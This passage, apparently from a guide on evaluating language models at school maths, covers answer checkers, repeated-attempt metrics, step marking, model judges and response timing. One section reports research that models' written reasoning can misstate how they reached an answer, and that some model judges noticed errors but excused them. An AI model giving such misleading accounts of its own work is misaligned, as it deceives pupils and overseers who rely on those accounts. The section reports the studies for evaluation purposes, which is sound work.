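The last reply only repeats the question, but it equals the answer key for every x, so a symbolic checker accepts it. The researcher has to decide whether to accept the answer with the missing unit, for which an exam marker might deduct a mark. A program that ignores units in order to accept such answers will also accept 12 m for 12 cm. Asking for "the length in centimetres" and marking only the number avoids the problem.

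Checkers often fail on far smaller details than these. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote nearly 5,000 correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers they were supposed to handle. Two of them, which were configurations of the same program, accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. They disagreed with each other on half the answers. A third checker allowed a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Models don't use all these forms equally often, so Xin's percentages don't translate directly into lost marks.

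Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real replies in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they also rejected about 14% of correct answers. They did worse on replies from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. Rule-based marking can therefore understate the gap between the best models and the rest.

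Model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison on 500 MATH problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the marker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share r of correct ones, the reported accuracy is

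a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

With this judge, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 79%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 59%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. The rule-based checker would give them 81% and 45%.

Good judges are much better than that, at least for final answers, which are far easier to mark than written steps. For MathArena, Dekoninck and colleagues used a symbolic checker and asked the model to restate any badly formatted answer. They also had a model judge mark the answers, and reviewed the disagreements by hand, which were fewer than 1% of answers. In August 2026 they replaced the symbolic checker with one based on a model judge. Huang and colleagues show the judge only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. This recovers some of the correct ones, and over 98% of the accepted answers are still correct.

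A school study with a few hundred replies hardly needs such tools, because one person can read all the rejected answers in an afternoon. Reading them would probably have shown what was wrong with Zhu and Chen's multiple-choice scores of 10% to 20%.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem and makes k independent attempts, each in a new chat. Researchers summarise the results in three ways.

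| Measure | Expected value | With p = 0.9 and k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | p | 90% |
| Success in at least one attempt (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 99.999% |
| Success in all attempts (pass^k) | pᵏ | 59% |

Average accuracy is the measure that matters for a pupil who asks once, as *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. Success in at least one attempt, which *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) describes as a measure of potential performance, is useful when the right attempt can be identified, for example by running a program against tests. A pupil with five different answers often can't tell which is right, though they can check answers to an equation by substituting each one back in.

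*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced success in every attempt as a measure of reliability. This measure also matters to teachers, because if five pupils ask this model about the same problem, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer, and in a class of 30 the chance is 96%.

In practice, researchers have to estimate these numbers from a limited set of runs. If a model is right in 9 runs out of 10, putting 0.9 into p⁵ gives 59%, but this method overestimates on average. The unbiased estimate uses the runs themselves. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 126 of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 126/252, or 50%. In general, with c correct runs out of n, it is

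C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For at least one success, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). If every run fails, this gives zero, but as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions, the model's true chance may still be above zero.

The all-attempts score for a whole test has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged. A model that has a 90% chance on each of ten problems gets all five attempts right on about 59% of them. A model that always solves nine of the problems and never solves the tenth has both an average accuracy and an all-attempts score of 90%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that the average of pᵏ is never lower than the kth power of the average p, so with five attempts, 59% is the lowest all-attempts score possible for a 90% average. A pupil who asks the first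 model twice may notice a slip because the answers will differ, but the second model may repeat its mistake on the tenth problem.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests models on auditing tasks, shows how far apart the measures can be. Over eight runs, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 87% of the tasks and every time on 44%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded every time on only about 5%. The choice of measure can also change a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44% of attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 28%, but each succeeded every time on 18% of the tasks.

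Many papers on AI agents report only average accuracy, often from a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises them for rarely stating how many runs they used. More runs reduce the noise on a given set of problems, but the width of a confidence interval for accuracy across the whole course still depends on the number of problems.

### ORCA and the 63% ceiling

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, October 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, such as compound interest, body mass index and lottery odds. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.0%, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Yet GPT-5 had scored 94.6% on the AIME 2025 contest. Yanatma's Euronews article, *Which AI chatbot is the best at simple math?*, reported the ORCA results as a roughly 40% chance that an AI gets everyday maths wrong.

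The settings are probably part of the explanation. Herambourg and colleagues used the free models on the companies' own chat pages, and don't state the reasoning settings or whether they repeated any runs. OpenAI's 94.6% came from GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the most a ChatGPT user could expect. A free user might get the fast model or, past the usage limit, the mini version. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, code execution in the Claude apps was available only on paid plans, so a free user's Claude had to do long calculations without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did much better with reasoning, scoring 61 on an index of ten tests, compared with 49 without it, as the magazine R&D World reported.

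ORCA's problems also differ from AIME's. AIME setters keep the arithmetic easy, but one ORCA problem is to find what $50,000 grows to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The method is simple, but the model has to work out 50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)⁷⁸ to the cent. Only 147 of ORCA's 500 questions are on mathematics and unit conversion. Gemini scored 83% on those and 43% on the 128 physics questions.

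To be marked correct, an answer had to match an online calculator's displayed result exactly after rounding, although a model that gave too few decimals got one chance to add more. DeepSeek scored zero on the savings question for answering $53,890.45 instead of $53,892.27, an error of less than 0.01%. Rounding and precision accounted for 35% of all errors, calculation for 33%, wrong methods or formulas for 13% and wrong assumptions for 12%. Counting every rounding error as correct would have raised the average score from about 55% to 70%. That estimate is generous because some rounding errors were real mistakes. For example, Gemini calculated a body mass index of 31.874 and rounded it to 31.8.

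Some answer keys depend on assumptions that the questions don't state. In one question, a 35-year-old has $40,000, saves $500 a month until age 67 and earns 7% a year, compounded annually. The key is $1,009,919.76, and Grok answered $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to a slip of about $50 in one term, but a slip that small can't explain a gap of $46,000. Adding each year's $6,000 at the end of the year gives the key, while adding it at the start gives Grok's answer to the cent, and the question doesn't specify which. Another question gives "a current of 5 mA" for seven lights connected in parallel. Claude took this as the current through each light, but the key is based on 5 mA as the total, so Claude's answer was seven times the key's.

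Several of the test's authors work for Omni Calculator, the company whose online calculators supplied the answer key. Omni researchers wrote the questions to fit those calculators and left out the most trivial ones, and Omni staff reviewed the paper. The paper's main recommendation is to combine language models with dedicated calculation software. That advice is sensible, and many of the errors were real. For example, ChatGPT put the odds of matching five of six lottery balls at 1 in 401,397, when they are 1 in 520,521. But when a question was ambiguous, the answer from Omni's own calculator was counted as correct.

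Siuda told Yanatma that the rankings might change if the team repeated the test, but that numerical reliability would probably remain a weakness. All five models now have newer successors, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to current tools. A more useful repeat would run each model with and without code, and mark the answers both exactly and with a small tolerance, to show how many of the lost marks came from the models and how many from the way the test was run.

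## Scoring the written steps

A step score can tell a sound solution with one slip from a lucky guess, which final-answer accuracy can't.

### Four qualities behind one mark

A "logic" mark usually mixes four qualities:

- valid inference: each step follows from the problem or from earlier steps
- completeness: the solution contains every step the reader needs
- correct calculation: the arithmetic and algebra contain no slips
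- clarity: the reader can follow the solution

The table shows the marks for four replies to the earlier exercise, which was to find the value of k for which x² − 6x + k = 0 has two equal roots.

| Reply | Answer | Inference | Completeness | Calculation | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The discriminant must be zero, so 36 − 4k = 0 and k = 9. | Right | Valid | Complete | Correct | Clear |
| k must be a perfect square above 6, so k = 9. | Right | Invalid | No derivation | No slip | Clear |
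| The discriminant must be zero, so 36 + 4k = 0 and k = −9. | Wrong | Valid | Complete | One sign slip | Clear |
| It has to be (x − 3)², so k = 9. | Right | Valid | Reason missing | Correct | Terse |

The perfect-square rule gives the right answer here by accident. For x² − 10x + k it gives 16, the first square above 10, but the correct k is 25. A pupil who learns this rule is worse off than one who sees the sign error, yet the reply with the rule scores higher on final-answer accuracy. How many marks the last reply should lose depends on the reader, since a pupil who can complete the square may need nothing more, while an exam board may want the reason written out.

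One remedy is to mark each quality separately. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Lopez Orozco, Cruz Soto and Peñaloza Pérez describe having GPT-4-Turbo mark 105 replies from six models on five criteria, each with four levels. Scores on the criteria mostly rose and fell together, and the three researchers wonder whether clarity and completeness are one dimension. Good solutions may be good on every criterion, or a marker with a good overall impression of a reply may give it high marks on everything. These data can't separate the two explanations. Replies that are clear but invalid, like the perfect-square one, make a useful test, because if the marker gives them high marks for reasoning, that score mostly measures fluency.

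### Labelling the steps

The marker first splits the solution into steps, usually one claim or calculation each, and then labels every step with a rubric. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* used four labels:

- conditionally correct: the step is right, given whatever came before it
- procedural error: a copying, arithmetic or algebra mistake without a misunderstanding behind it
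- conceptual error: a misused or misunderstood idea, including a misreading of the problem
- impasse: the solver can't continue

In the reply with the sign slip, "the discriminant must be zero" is conditionally correct and 36 + 4k = 0 is a procedural error. The last step, k = −9, is conditionally correct because it follows from the line before. The reply gets credit for two of its three steps. The perfect-square reply consists of one conceptual error and gets no credit.

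The share of correct steps depends on how many steps the marker divides a solution into. If a solution has one sign error, the marker might count one wrong step in three, or one in five if squaring a number and rearranging the equation count as separate steps. A long-winded solution can also score higher despite the same error, because it has more correct steps. Two markers scoring the same solution should therefore use the same numbered steps, and it helps to record where the first error occurs as well as the number of errors.

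A model can find the wrong step in a solution and still get no credit because it numbers the steps differently from the answer key. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, report that GPT-5 solved 97.4% of a set of grade-school problems but found the first wrong step in only 4.8% of the flawed solutions to them. One of their examples suggests a reason. A solution for tan 315° gives sine and cosine the wrong signs in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 described exactly this mistake and placed it in step 3, but the answer key counts from 0 and has it in step 2, so GPT-4 got no credit. If models often count from 1, many correct diagnoses will get no credit. Asking the model to copy out the faulty line avoids this problem. The study's marking of final answers looks doubtful too, because it reports that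 GPT-5 solved just 30.5% of its MATH problems, while Liu and colleagues measured 99.2% on another selection from MATH.

### How far two markers agree

Two people should label at least a sample of the solutions without seeing each other's labels. Suppose they label 100 steps with these results.

| | Marker B: correct | Marker B: error |
|---|---|---|
| Marker A: correct | 85 | 5 |
| Marker A: error | 5 | 5 |

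They agree on 90 steps out of 100, which sounds good. But each marker calls 90% of steps correct, so even if they labelled at random at those rates they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the markers achieve. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

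A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. The low value in the example reflects real disagreement, since the markers agreed on only five of the 15 steps in which at least one of them saw an error. Kappa also depends on how rare errors are, so a study should print the table as well.

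For marks on a scale, such as 0 to 6, researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between 2 and 6 counts 16 times as much as one between 2 and 3.

### Two studies from 2025

*Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* tested four models on problems chosen because models tend to get them wrong. It used ten problems of each of three types, and every model attempted each problem three times. The table shows correct answers out of 30.

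| Problem type | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two five-digit numbers | 2 | 28 | 4 | 30 |
| Find two numbers from their sum and product | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Find whole numbers x and y that satisfy an equation such as 2x³ = 3y² | 8 | 21 | 20 | 25 |

Scoring the steps shows where the models lost marks. Most steps were conditionally correct, even in the sets with many wrong answers. GPT-4o's errors were mostly procedural. Conceptual errors appeared mainly in the third problem type, for every model except o1. The difference between procedural and conceptual errors matters for a tutoring tool because a calculator can fix multiplication mistakes but not a misunderstanding of the problem.

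The labels are less certain. The model o1 assigned them, including those for its own solutions, and a human expert then checked 70 steps, all from multiplication problems. Kappa between the expert and o1 was 0.737, against 0.366 when GPT-4o was the labeller. The expert saw the models' labels before judging, which probably raised both figures. In three of the labelled sets, which together contain 12 wrong answers, o1 found no clear error. If every step is right and the last one gives the answer, the answer is right too, so o1 must have missed errors in these sets. The paper suggests that models are prone to subtle numerical inaccuracies, but those are procedural errors and should have been labelled as such.

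In *Evaluation of LLMs for mathematical problem solving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 on five dimensions: final answer, completeness of steps, validity of steps, intermediate calculations and understanding of the problem. They used 5,000 problems from GSM8K, 500 from MATH and 140 university questions. They also gave each solution to the university questions a mark from 1 to 5.

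| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 50.0% | 42.6% | 53.9% |
| MATH, accuracy | 36.8% | 51.1% | 54.7% |
| University questions, accuracy | 35.6% | 42.8% | 54.4% |
| Optimisation, average mark | 4.46 | 4.07 | 4.80 |
| Computational finance, average mark | 4.36 | 3.63 | 3.68 |
| Statistical inference, average mark | 4.51 | 2.38 | 3.21 |

The five dimensions are sensible, but the scores are hard to use. Wang and colleagues' GSM8K scores are far too low for these models; most of the models in Jahin and colleagues' tests scored 94% to 97%. Wang and colleagues instructed the models to return a "pure number" without explanation, and a program marked the answers by exact matching. This probably lowered the scores a lot, and it left no steps to judge. The GSM8K scores in their text, 54.7% for GPT-4o and 54.4% for DeepSeek-V3, also differ from those in their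 table.

On the university questions, GPT-4o has the lowest accuracy but the highest average mark in two of the three subjects. The marker may partly explain this, as it ran on DeepSeek-V3, one of the models under test. The scale also mixes the four qualities. A mark of 3 means that the main method is right but the solution has "explanation or calculation problems", so a miscalculation and a missing reason can earn the same mark. A breakdown of faults is more useful to a teacher than the average mark of about 4.4. When the team sorted GPT-4o's imperfect answers by their main fault, 39% lacked justification, 33% were imprecise and 9% left out steps.

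Newer models have replaced all the models in these two studies, and the best new ones can write complete Olympiad proofs, but some solutions with correct answers still contain weak steps. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that 66 of 996 solutions with correct answers (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less.

The rubric that human markers used in that study shows how easily the final answer gets back into a step score. It gives up to 7 points for the method and 3 for the right answer, minus deductions. The method earns 7 × M/N, where N is the number of expected steps and M is the number the solution gets right. If the equal-roots problem has three expected steps, the reply with the sign slip gets one of them right and earns 2.3 points. The perfect-square reply earns at least 3 for its answer. Before deductions, then, the invalid reply comes out ahead. Keeping the answer mark separate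 avoids this. (LiveK12Bench goes the other way, with a penalty for flawed process.)

### Models as markers

Marking steps by hand is slow, so most large studies use a model to mark them. The most encouraging evidence for this approach comes from *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026), which collected 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. Several models then marked the same answers using the question, the mark scheme and, for handwritten work, an image.

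On 6,013 mathematics answers, the two examiners agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.84. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had an average kappa of 0.86 with the two examiners. The difference of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.04, which suggests that the model was about as consistent as a second examiner. Its higher kappa doesn't show that it marks better than people do. Every examiner makes some random errors, and a comparison between two examiners contains both sets of errors. A model that makes few random errors can therefore agree with each examiner more closely than they agree with each other.

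All three authors work for Medly AI, a company that sells AI tutoring and marking, and the questions come from its own mock exams. The company has released part of the data, so outsiders can check some of the work. The study compares only total marks, which is a bigger limitation for a step score. One of its questions asks for the highest common factor of 84 and 126, with one mark for the method and one for the answer. A marker could give 1 out of 2 but credit the wrong part without changing the kappa.

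Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026) comes closer to marking steps. Models get handwritten undergraduate work in linear algebra, differential equations and computer science, with a list of possible deductions, and decide which ones apply. About 87% of the deductions don't apply, so a marker who never deducts anything would be right most of the time. Vals AI therefore scores models by averaging the share of real errors caught and the share of correct work left alone, which gives that marker 50%. If 13 of 100 possible deductions apply, a marker who catches 10 of the 13 errors and wrongly deducts twice is right on 95 of the 100 decisions but scores 87%.

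Claude Opus 5.5 led Vals AI's ranking of model judges in November 2026 with 91.3%, and much cheaper models came close. All of the top ten were lenient, failing to deduct for real errors more often than they deducted for correct work. In linear algebra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had noticed most of the errors it failed to deduct for but dismissed them as typing slips or minor ambiguities. Vals AI then added a sentence to the prompt telling models to give no benefit of the doubt. Scores moved by up to 4.5 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place, and the order at the top changed. A study that uses a model judge should therefore print the judge's full prompt, just as it prints the prompt for the models under test.

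Other results on school mathematics are much worse. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark 224 real high-school exam answers on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. Two human markers gave the same mark on 82% of a sample of 50 answers and never differed by two marks or more. The best model matched the expert's mark on 38% of the answers and was off by at least two marks on 26%. Gemini 3 Pro's largest errors most often involved giving partial credit that the rubric didn't allow.

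The two school studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Exact agreement is a stricter measure than weighted kappa, and it is harder to reach on a long problem with many marks than on a two-mark question. Fox and colleagues also used newer models. But good agreement on short exam questions doesn't show that a model can mark long solutions.

### From pupils' work to model output

Language models' solutions differ from pupils' in ways that matter for marking. The models' solutions are fluent and tidy, and on school problems nearly all of them end in the right answer.

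Mao and colleagues tested the same judges on 224 solutions written by models, and all four did better than on the pupils' work. Gemini 3 Pro's exact agreement with the expert rose from 38% to 68%. This does not settle the case for model judges, because these solutions may have been easier to score. They came from models of mixed ability that were prompted to write like pupils, and many contained errors. A wrong answer strongly suggests a mistake in the steps, and a judge that can solve the problem will detect the wrong answer.

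Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, removed that hint. They took problems mostly from GSM8K and MATH and damaged the solutions while keeping the right answers, by deleting a necessary step, shuffling the steps, dropping a premise from the question, or having a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. Claude Fable 5 recognised the most damaged solutions as flawed (83.4%), while GPT-5 recognised 51.6% and o1 25.2%. A group of 195 American adults reached 74.5% on an easier selection.

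One circular solution says that a boy must own 20 trucks because 20 is the number that fits the conditions, and it cites a few invented "principles". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation, t + 2t = 60, that it doesn't contain. Sun and colleagues found that model judges often solve the problem themselves, see that the answers match, and then overlook or excuse the flaws. To test whether the matching answer caused this, they replaced the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one in smaller open models, and many of the verdicts flipped.

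Some of these failures are arguable, because a reader who can fill in a skipped step may reasonably call the solution valid but incomplete. The human participants also did little better than chance on those cases. Failures on the circular and shuffled solutions are harder to excuse. The result may also explain part of the gap between GPT-4o's reasoning and accuracy scores in Jahin and colleagues' study, although the judge in that study would also have had to overlook wrong answers.

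Studies of other subjects and levels also suggest that a model judge's agreement with human experts in one setting may not hold in another. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could replace a human expert when grading solutions written by people, but failed when grading solutions written by models. On university-level proofs, *QEDBENCH* (2026) found even its strongest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, more generous than human experts in 38% of cases. Judges were too lenient in combinatorics, but in complex analysis they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that the experts allowed them to skip. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open models match leading models at passing or failing AI-written proofs, for 1% to 10% of the cost. That is useful for a study on a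 small budget, but matching the leading models is not a very high standard.

Judges can also be too strict with unusual methods. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, gave three fairly small open models worked solutions of equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The models accepted 92% to 98% of the correct solutions in standard form, but rejected 76% to 85% of the correct solutions that took a detour, such as doubling both sides first. A majority vote over seven attempts mostly made the untrained judges worse on these solutions, because the attempts shared the same mistake. On the equal-roots problem, a judge like this might reject a valid solution that calls the common root r, notes that 2r = 6, and concludes that k = r² = 9.

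Researchers can test the judge before relying on it. They take correct solutions from the models under test, break one step in each without changing the final answer, and count how many the judge catches. They then give it correct solutions that use unusual methods and count how many of those it wrongly flags. Both counts matter because errors are rare. Suppose 5% of solutions have a flawed step, and the judge catches 80% of the flawed solutions but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it flags 40 flawed and about 48 sound ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. A person should read every flagged solution before the study reports a step score.

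### Whether the steps are how the model got there

Even a perfect step score measures only the written steps. There is good evidence that these steps may not record how the model found the answer, although researchers who call the result a "reasoning" score often assume that they do.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path while working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations.

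Longer explanations can be misleading too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites experiments in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and instead justified whichever option the model had chosen. The paper also cites cases where a model made an error in its steps but still gave the correct answer, which suggests that the model did some of the work outside the written text.

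The most exact measurements come from very small models. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. All the training solutions were valid. On problems as long as the longest in training, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution. On problems about 50% longer, 31.6% did. Around half of those invalid solutions contained no visible mistake in form or arithmetic, so a marker would have to compare each step with the problem to find the fault.

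In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening part of every training solution. With the lightest scrambling, the models learned to write scrambled openings too, and their answers were as accurate as before, though none of their solutions was valid. Writing out a solution still helped, since on the longest training problems the models that did so got 99% right, compared with 25% for models trained to give only the answer. A text can therefore help a model reach the answer without being a correct derivation of it. These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to leading systems.

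Many companies that sell reasoning models show only a summary of the text in which the model works on the problem, followed by a polished solution. A study that marks the polished solution is therefore scoring a write-up rather than the original working.

A pupil can learn from a written solution even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Textbook solutions seldom show how the author found the method either. If a solution explains that equal roots need a zero discriminant and then solves 36 − 4k = 0, the pupil can check each line and use the same method on x² − 10x + k. A high step score from a marker that has passed the tests above is good evidence that a model writes solutions worth reading.

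A step score is weaker evidence about how a model will do on the next problem than about the solution being scored. If the model found an answer such as k = 9 by a shortcut and then wrote a standard derivation, the step score would not reveal the shortcut, but a run with altered numbers might. A high step score also does not show that the model can find the mistake in a pupil's working, which needs a separate test.

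## Measuring response time

Response time is the easiest of the four scores to collect because it needs no answer key or marker. It depends on the model, but also on the length of the answer, how busy the company's servers were and which settings the researcher chose. Studies usually report one average per model and treat it as a property of the model alone.

### What the clock measures

A reply arrives in two stages. First the pupil waits for the first token, while the request travels to a server and queues there, and the model reads the prompt. Then the model writes the rest at a fairly steady speed. This gives

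total time = time to first token + tokens written ÷ generation speed.

A 600-token reply generated at 100 tokens per second, after a one-second wait, takes 1 + 600/100 = 7 seconds. If the model first writes 6,000 reasoning tokens, a visible reply of the same length takes 1 + 6,600/100 = 67 seconds, almost ten times as long.

In the second case, the first token of any kind comes after one second, but the pupil sees nothing for 61 seconds. Researchers who report time to first token should therefore state whether they measured to the first token of any kind or the first visible one.

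It should also state where response time was measured. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of model servers, starts timing when the user's computer sends the request, so its figures include network delay. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) defines the wait as starting when the request reaches the server. Claims about how long pupils wait should rest on times measured on the pupil's device.

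The same paper gives a typical reading speed of about 6 tokens per second. At that speed a pupil needs 100 seconds to read the 600-token reply, while the model finishes writing it in 6. If the application shows text as it arrives, doubling the generation speed would cut the total time from 7 seconds to 4, but the pupil would finish reading no sooner. The wait for the first visible word therefore matters much more than the total. If the application holds the reply back until it is complete, for example to check it, the pupil waits the full time.

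### Why the same question can take 6 seconds or 450

The reasoning setting can change response time more than the choice of model does. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) includes a multiple-choice test in which GPT-5's median time to first token was 0.9 seconds at minimal reasoning, 9.4 at medium and 22.3 at high. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, took 17.8 seconds at high. A table comparing GPT-5-nano at high with GPT-5 at minimal would make the smaller model look about twenty times slower.

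Response times can vary widely even with fixed settings. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same request to eight models once an hour for five days and capped the replies at 512 tokens. Llama-3.1-405B, running on Together AI's servers, took between 6.5 and 450 seconds. On one day it was faster than Llama-3.1-70B, which is about a sixth of its size and also ran on Together AI's servers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 4% of its average time. Bian and colleagues suggest queues for scarce hardware or disturbances in the cloud systems as possible causes of the variation.

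Response times also vary with the user's location and payment plan. For Llama-3.1-70B, the standard deviation of response time was 135% of the average for requests from Wisconsin and 43% for requests from South Carolina. Paying OpenAI for priority processing cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.4 seconds to 5.1. A school on a standard plan may therefore wait nearly twice as long as a researcher who paid for priority.

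Demand also follows the working week. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, while the quality of its work stayed fairly stable over the five days. But quality may vary too. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Its average score was 0.63 out of 1. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation over time, with a swing of 0.14 between the highest and lowest points. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers switch to cheaper ways of running a model when demand is high, but they did not test this, and one task on one model is limited evidence. Still, spreading the runs over the week takes little extra effort and makes both accuracy and response-time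 scores less dependent on when the model is tested.

### A sound timing procedure

A researcher can control most of these influences, or at least make them visible:

1. Send every model the same questions from the same place, with the models in random order, so that a busy hour doesn't fall on only one of them.
2. Repeat the whole set at several hours of the day, on weekdays and at the weekend.
3. For each reply, record the time to the first visible token, the total time, and the number of visible and reasoning tokens.
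4. Report the median and the slowest cases, such as the time that 95% of replies beat.
5. Report correct answers, wrong answers and failed requests separately.

The median is important because one stuck request can distort the average. If nine replies take 6 seconds and one takes 450, the average is about 50 seconds, which is far from any of the actual times. The median is 6 seconds, but it doesn't reflect the long wait, so the study should report the slow cases too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, recommends publishing the 50th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The last two need a lot of data, because with only 20 replies the 95th percentile depends on the slowest one or two.

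Wrong answers can distort a speed ranking in either direction. Suppose one model solves 80 questions in 10 seconds each and gives up on the other 20 after 2 seconds each. Its average is 8.4 seconds, so it looks faster than a model that solves all 100 in 10 seconds each. Other models take a long time to fail, which raises their average. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), replies could run to 120,000 tokens, and Gemma 4 reached that limit without a valid answer in 49 of 200 attempts at chess puzzles. At 100 tokens per second, each of those failures would take 20 minutes.

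### Similar accuracy, very different times

Jahin and colleagues also timed their eight models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fastest, averaging 4.2 seconds. They didn't report how much the times varied, so readers can't tell whether Gemini would still beat a model that took 5 seconds if the test were run again. Vals AI timed several of the same models on its 500 MATH problems, which provides a rough check.

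| Model | Jahin and colleagues | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.8%, 4.2 s | 88.0%, 3.4 s |
| o3-mini | 97.1%, 6.8 s | 91.8%, 14.4 s |
| o1 | 96.9%, 15.0 s | 90.4%, 23.5 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.8%, 81 s | 92.2%, 156 s |

The four models rank in the same order of speed in both tests, but three of them took roughly one and a half to two times as long in Vals AI's test. More than half of Jahin and colleagues' problems were grade-school questions, which probably needed less reasoning. The ranking seems fairly trustworthy where the gaps between models are large, but each time in seconds applies only to one set of problems on one set of servers. All four models now have successors.

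The better models now have similar accuracy on the MATH problems, but their response times still differ. These are some of Vals AI's results from January 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 32 s |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.8% | 12 s |
| GPT OSS 120B | 94.8% | 16 s |
| o3 | 94.6% | 17 s |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 94.6% | 143 s |
| GLM 4.5 | 94.0% | 85 s |

The scores of GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 differ by one problem out of 500, but Qwen 3 took twelve times as long. That is a good reason to prefer GPT-5 Mini for a tool that answers pupils directly, provided the difference in speed persists on the servers the tool will use.

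The accuracy gained from extra reasoning time also varies widely between models. Turning reasoning on raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 76.8% to 91.6% and its response time from 6 seconds to 94. For an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, response time rose from 9.5 seconds to 24, and accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points, equivalent to one more problem solved.

Counting tokens as well as seconds can show whether a model is slow because it writes a lot or because it generates text slowly. On one problem, Vals AI found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 26,000 characters and o3-mini about 10,000. R1's average response time was eleven times as long as o3-mini's. If that problem is typical, length explains a factor of 2.6, so most of the difference must come from R1's generation speed or from waiting for the server.

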